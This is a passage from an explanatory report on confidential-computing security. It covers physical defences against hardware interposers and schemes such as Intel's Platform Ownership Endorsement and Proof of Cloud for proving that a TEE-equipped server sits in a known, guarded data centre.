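Guards, cameras and sealed cases are the main defence against interposers. They are expensive, so a small company is usually better off renting space in a well-guarded data centre than building one. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes custom motherboards as an addition to these measures, partly to protect against physical attacks.

Apple's component imaging could catch hardware altered before delivery, but few buyers could afford to copy it. Physical custody of the hardware also doesn't protect against a trusted technician who abuses their access or a government order to the operator. The essay on permissionless TEEs speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root keys. If so, a government that could compel both the chipmaker and the cloud company might defeat the TEE's protection without touching the server.

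#### Proof that a machine stands in a known data centre

A standard attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so according to the essay, someone could run it in a basement and get a TDX report that looks the same as one from Google. The report lacks a signature from the company that has custody of the machine.

Microsoft's Azure already signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in Azure, but customers can't match the Microsoft code underneath to its published source. Amazon's Nitro system puts Amazon's signature and the measurements in one simple document, but it lacks the memory encryption of TDX and SEV-SNP. Google signs such statements for its Confidential Space service, which runs only containers.

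Intel has proposed a common method called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each TDX report contains an identifier for the processor's current installation, and the data centre operator signs a statement saying it controls the processor with that identifier. A factory reset produces a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, which would help an operator recover after a key theft. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

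Proof of Cloud, a project supported by several blockchain companies, instead sends people to verify that a particular provider holds a particular machine. It can work without the provider's signature, but visiting every processor is slow and expensive. Both methods would make it harder to pass off a server in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. Neither can detect an interposer that an employee installs after the operator has signed or the visitors have left.
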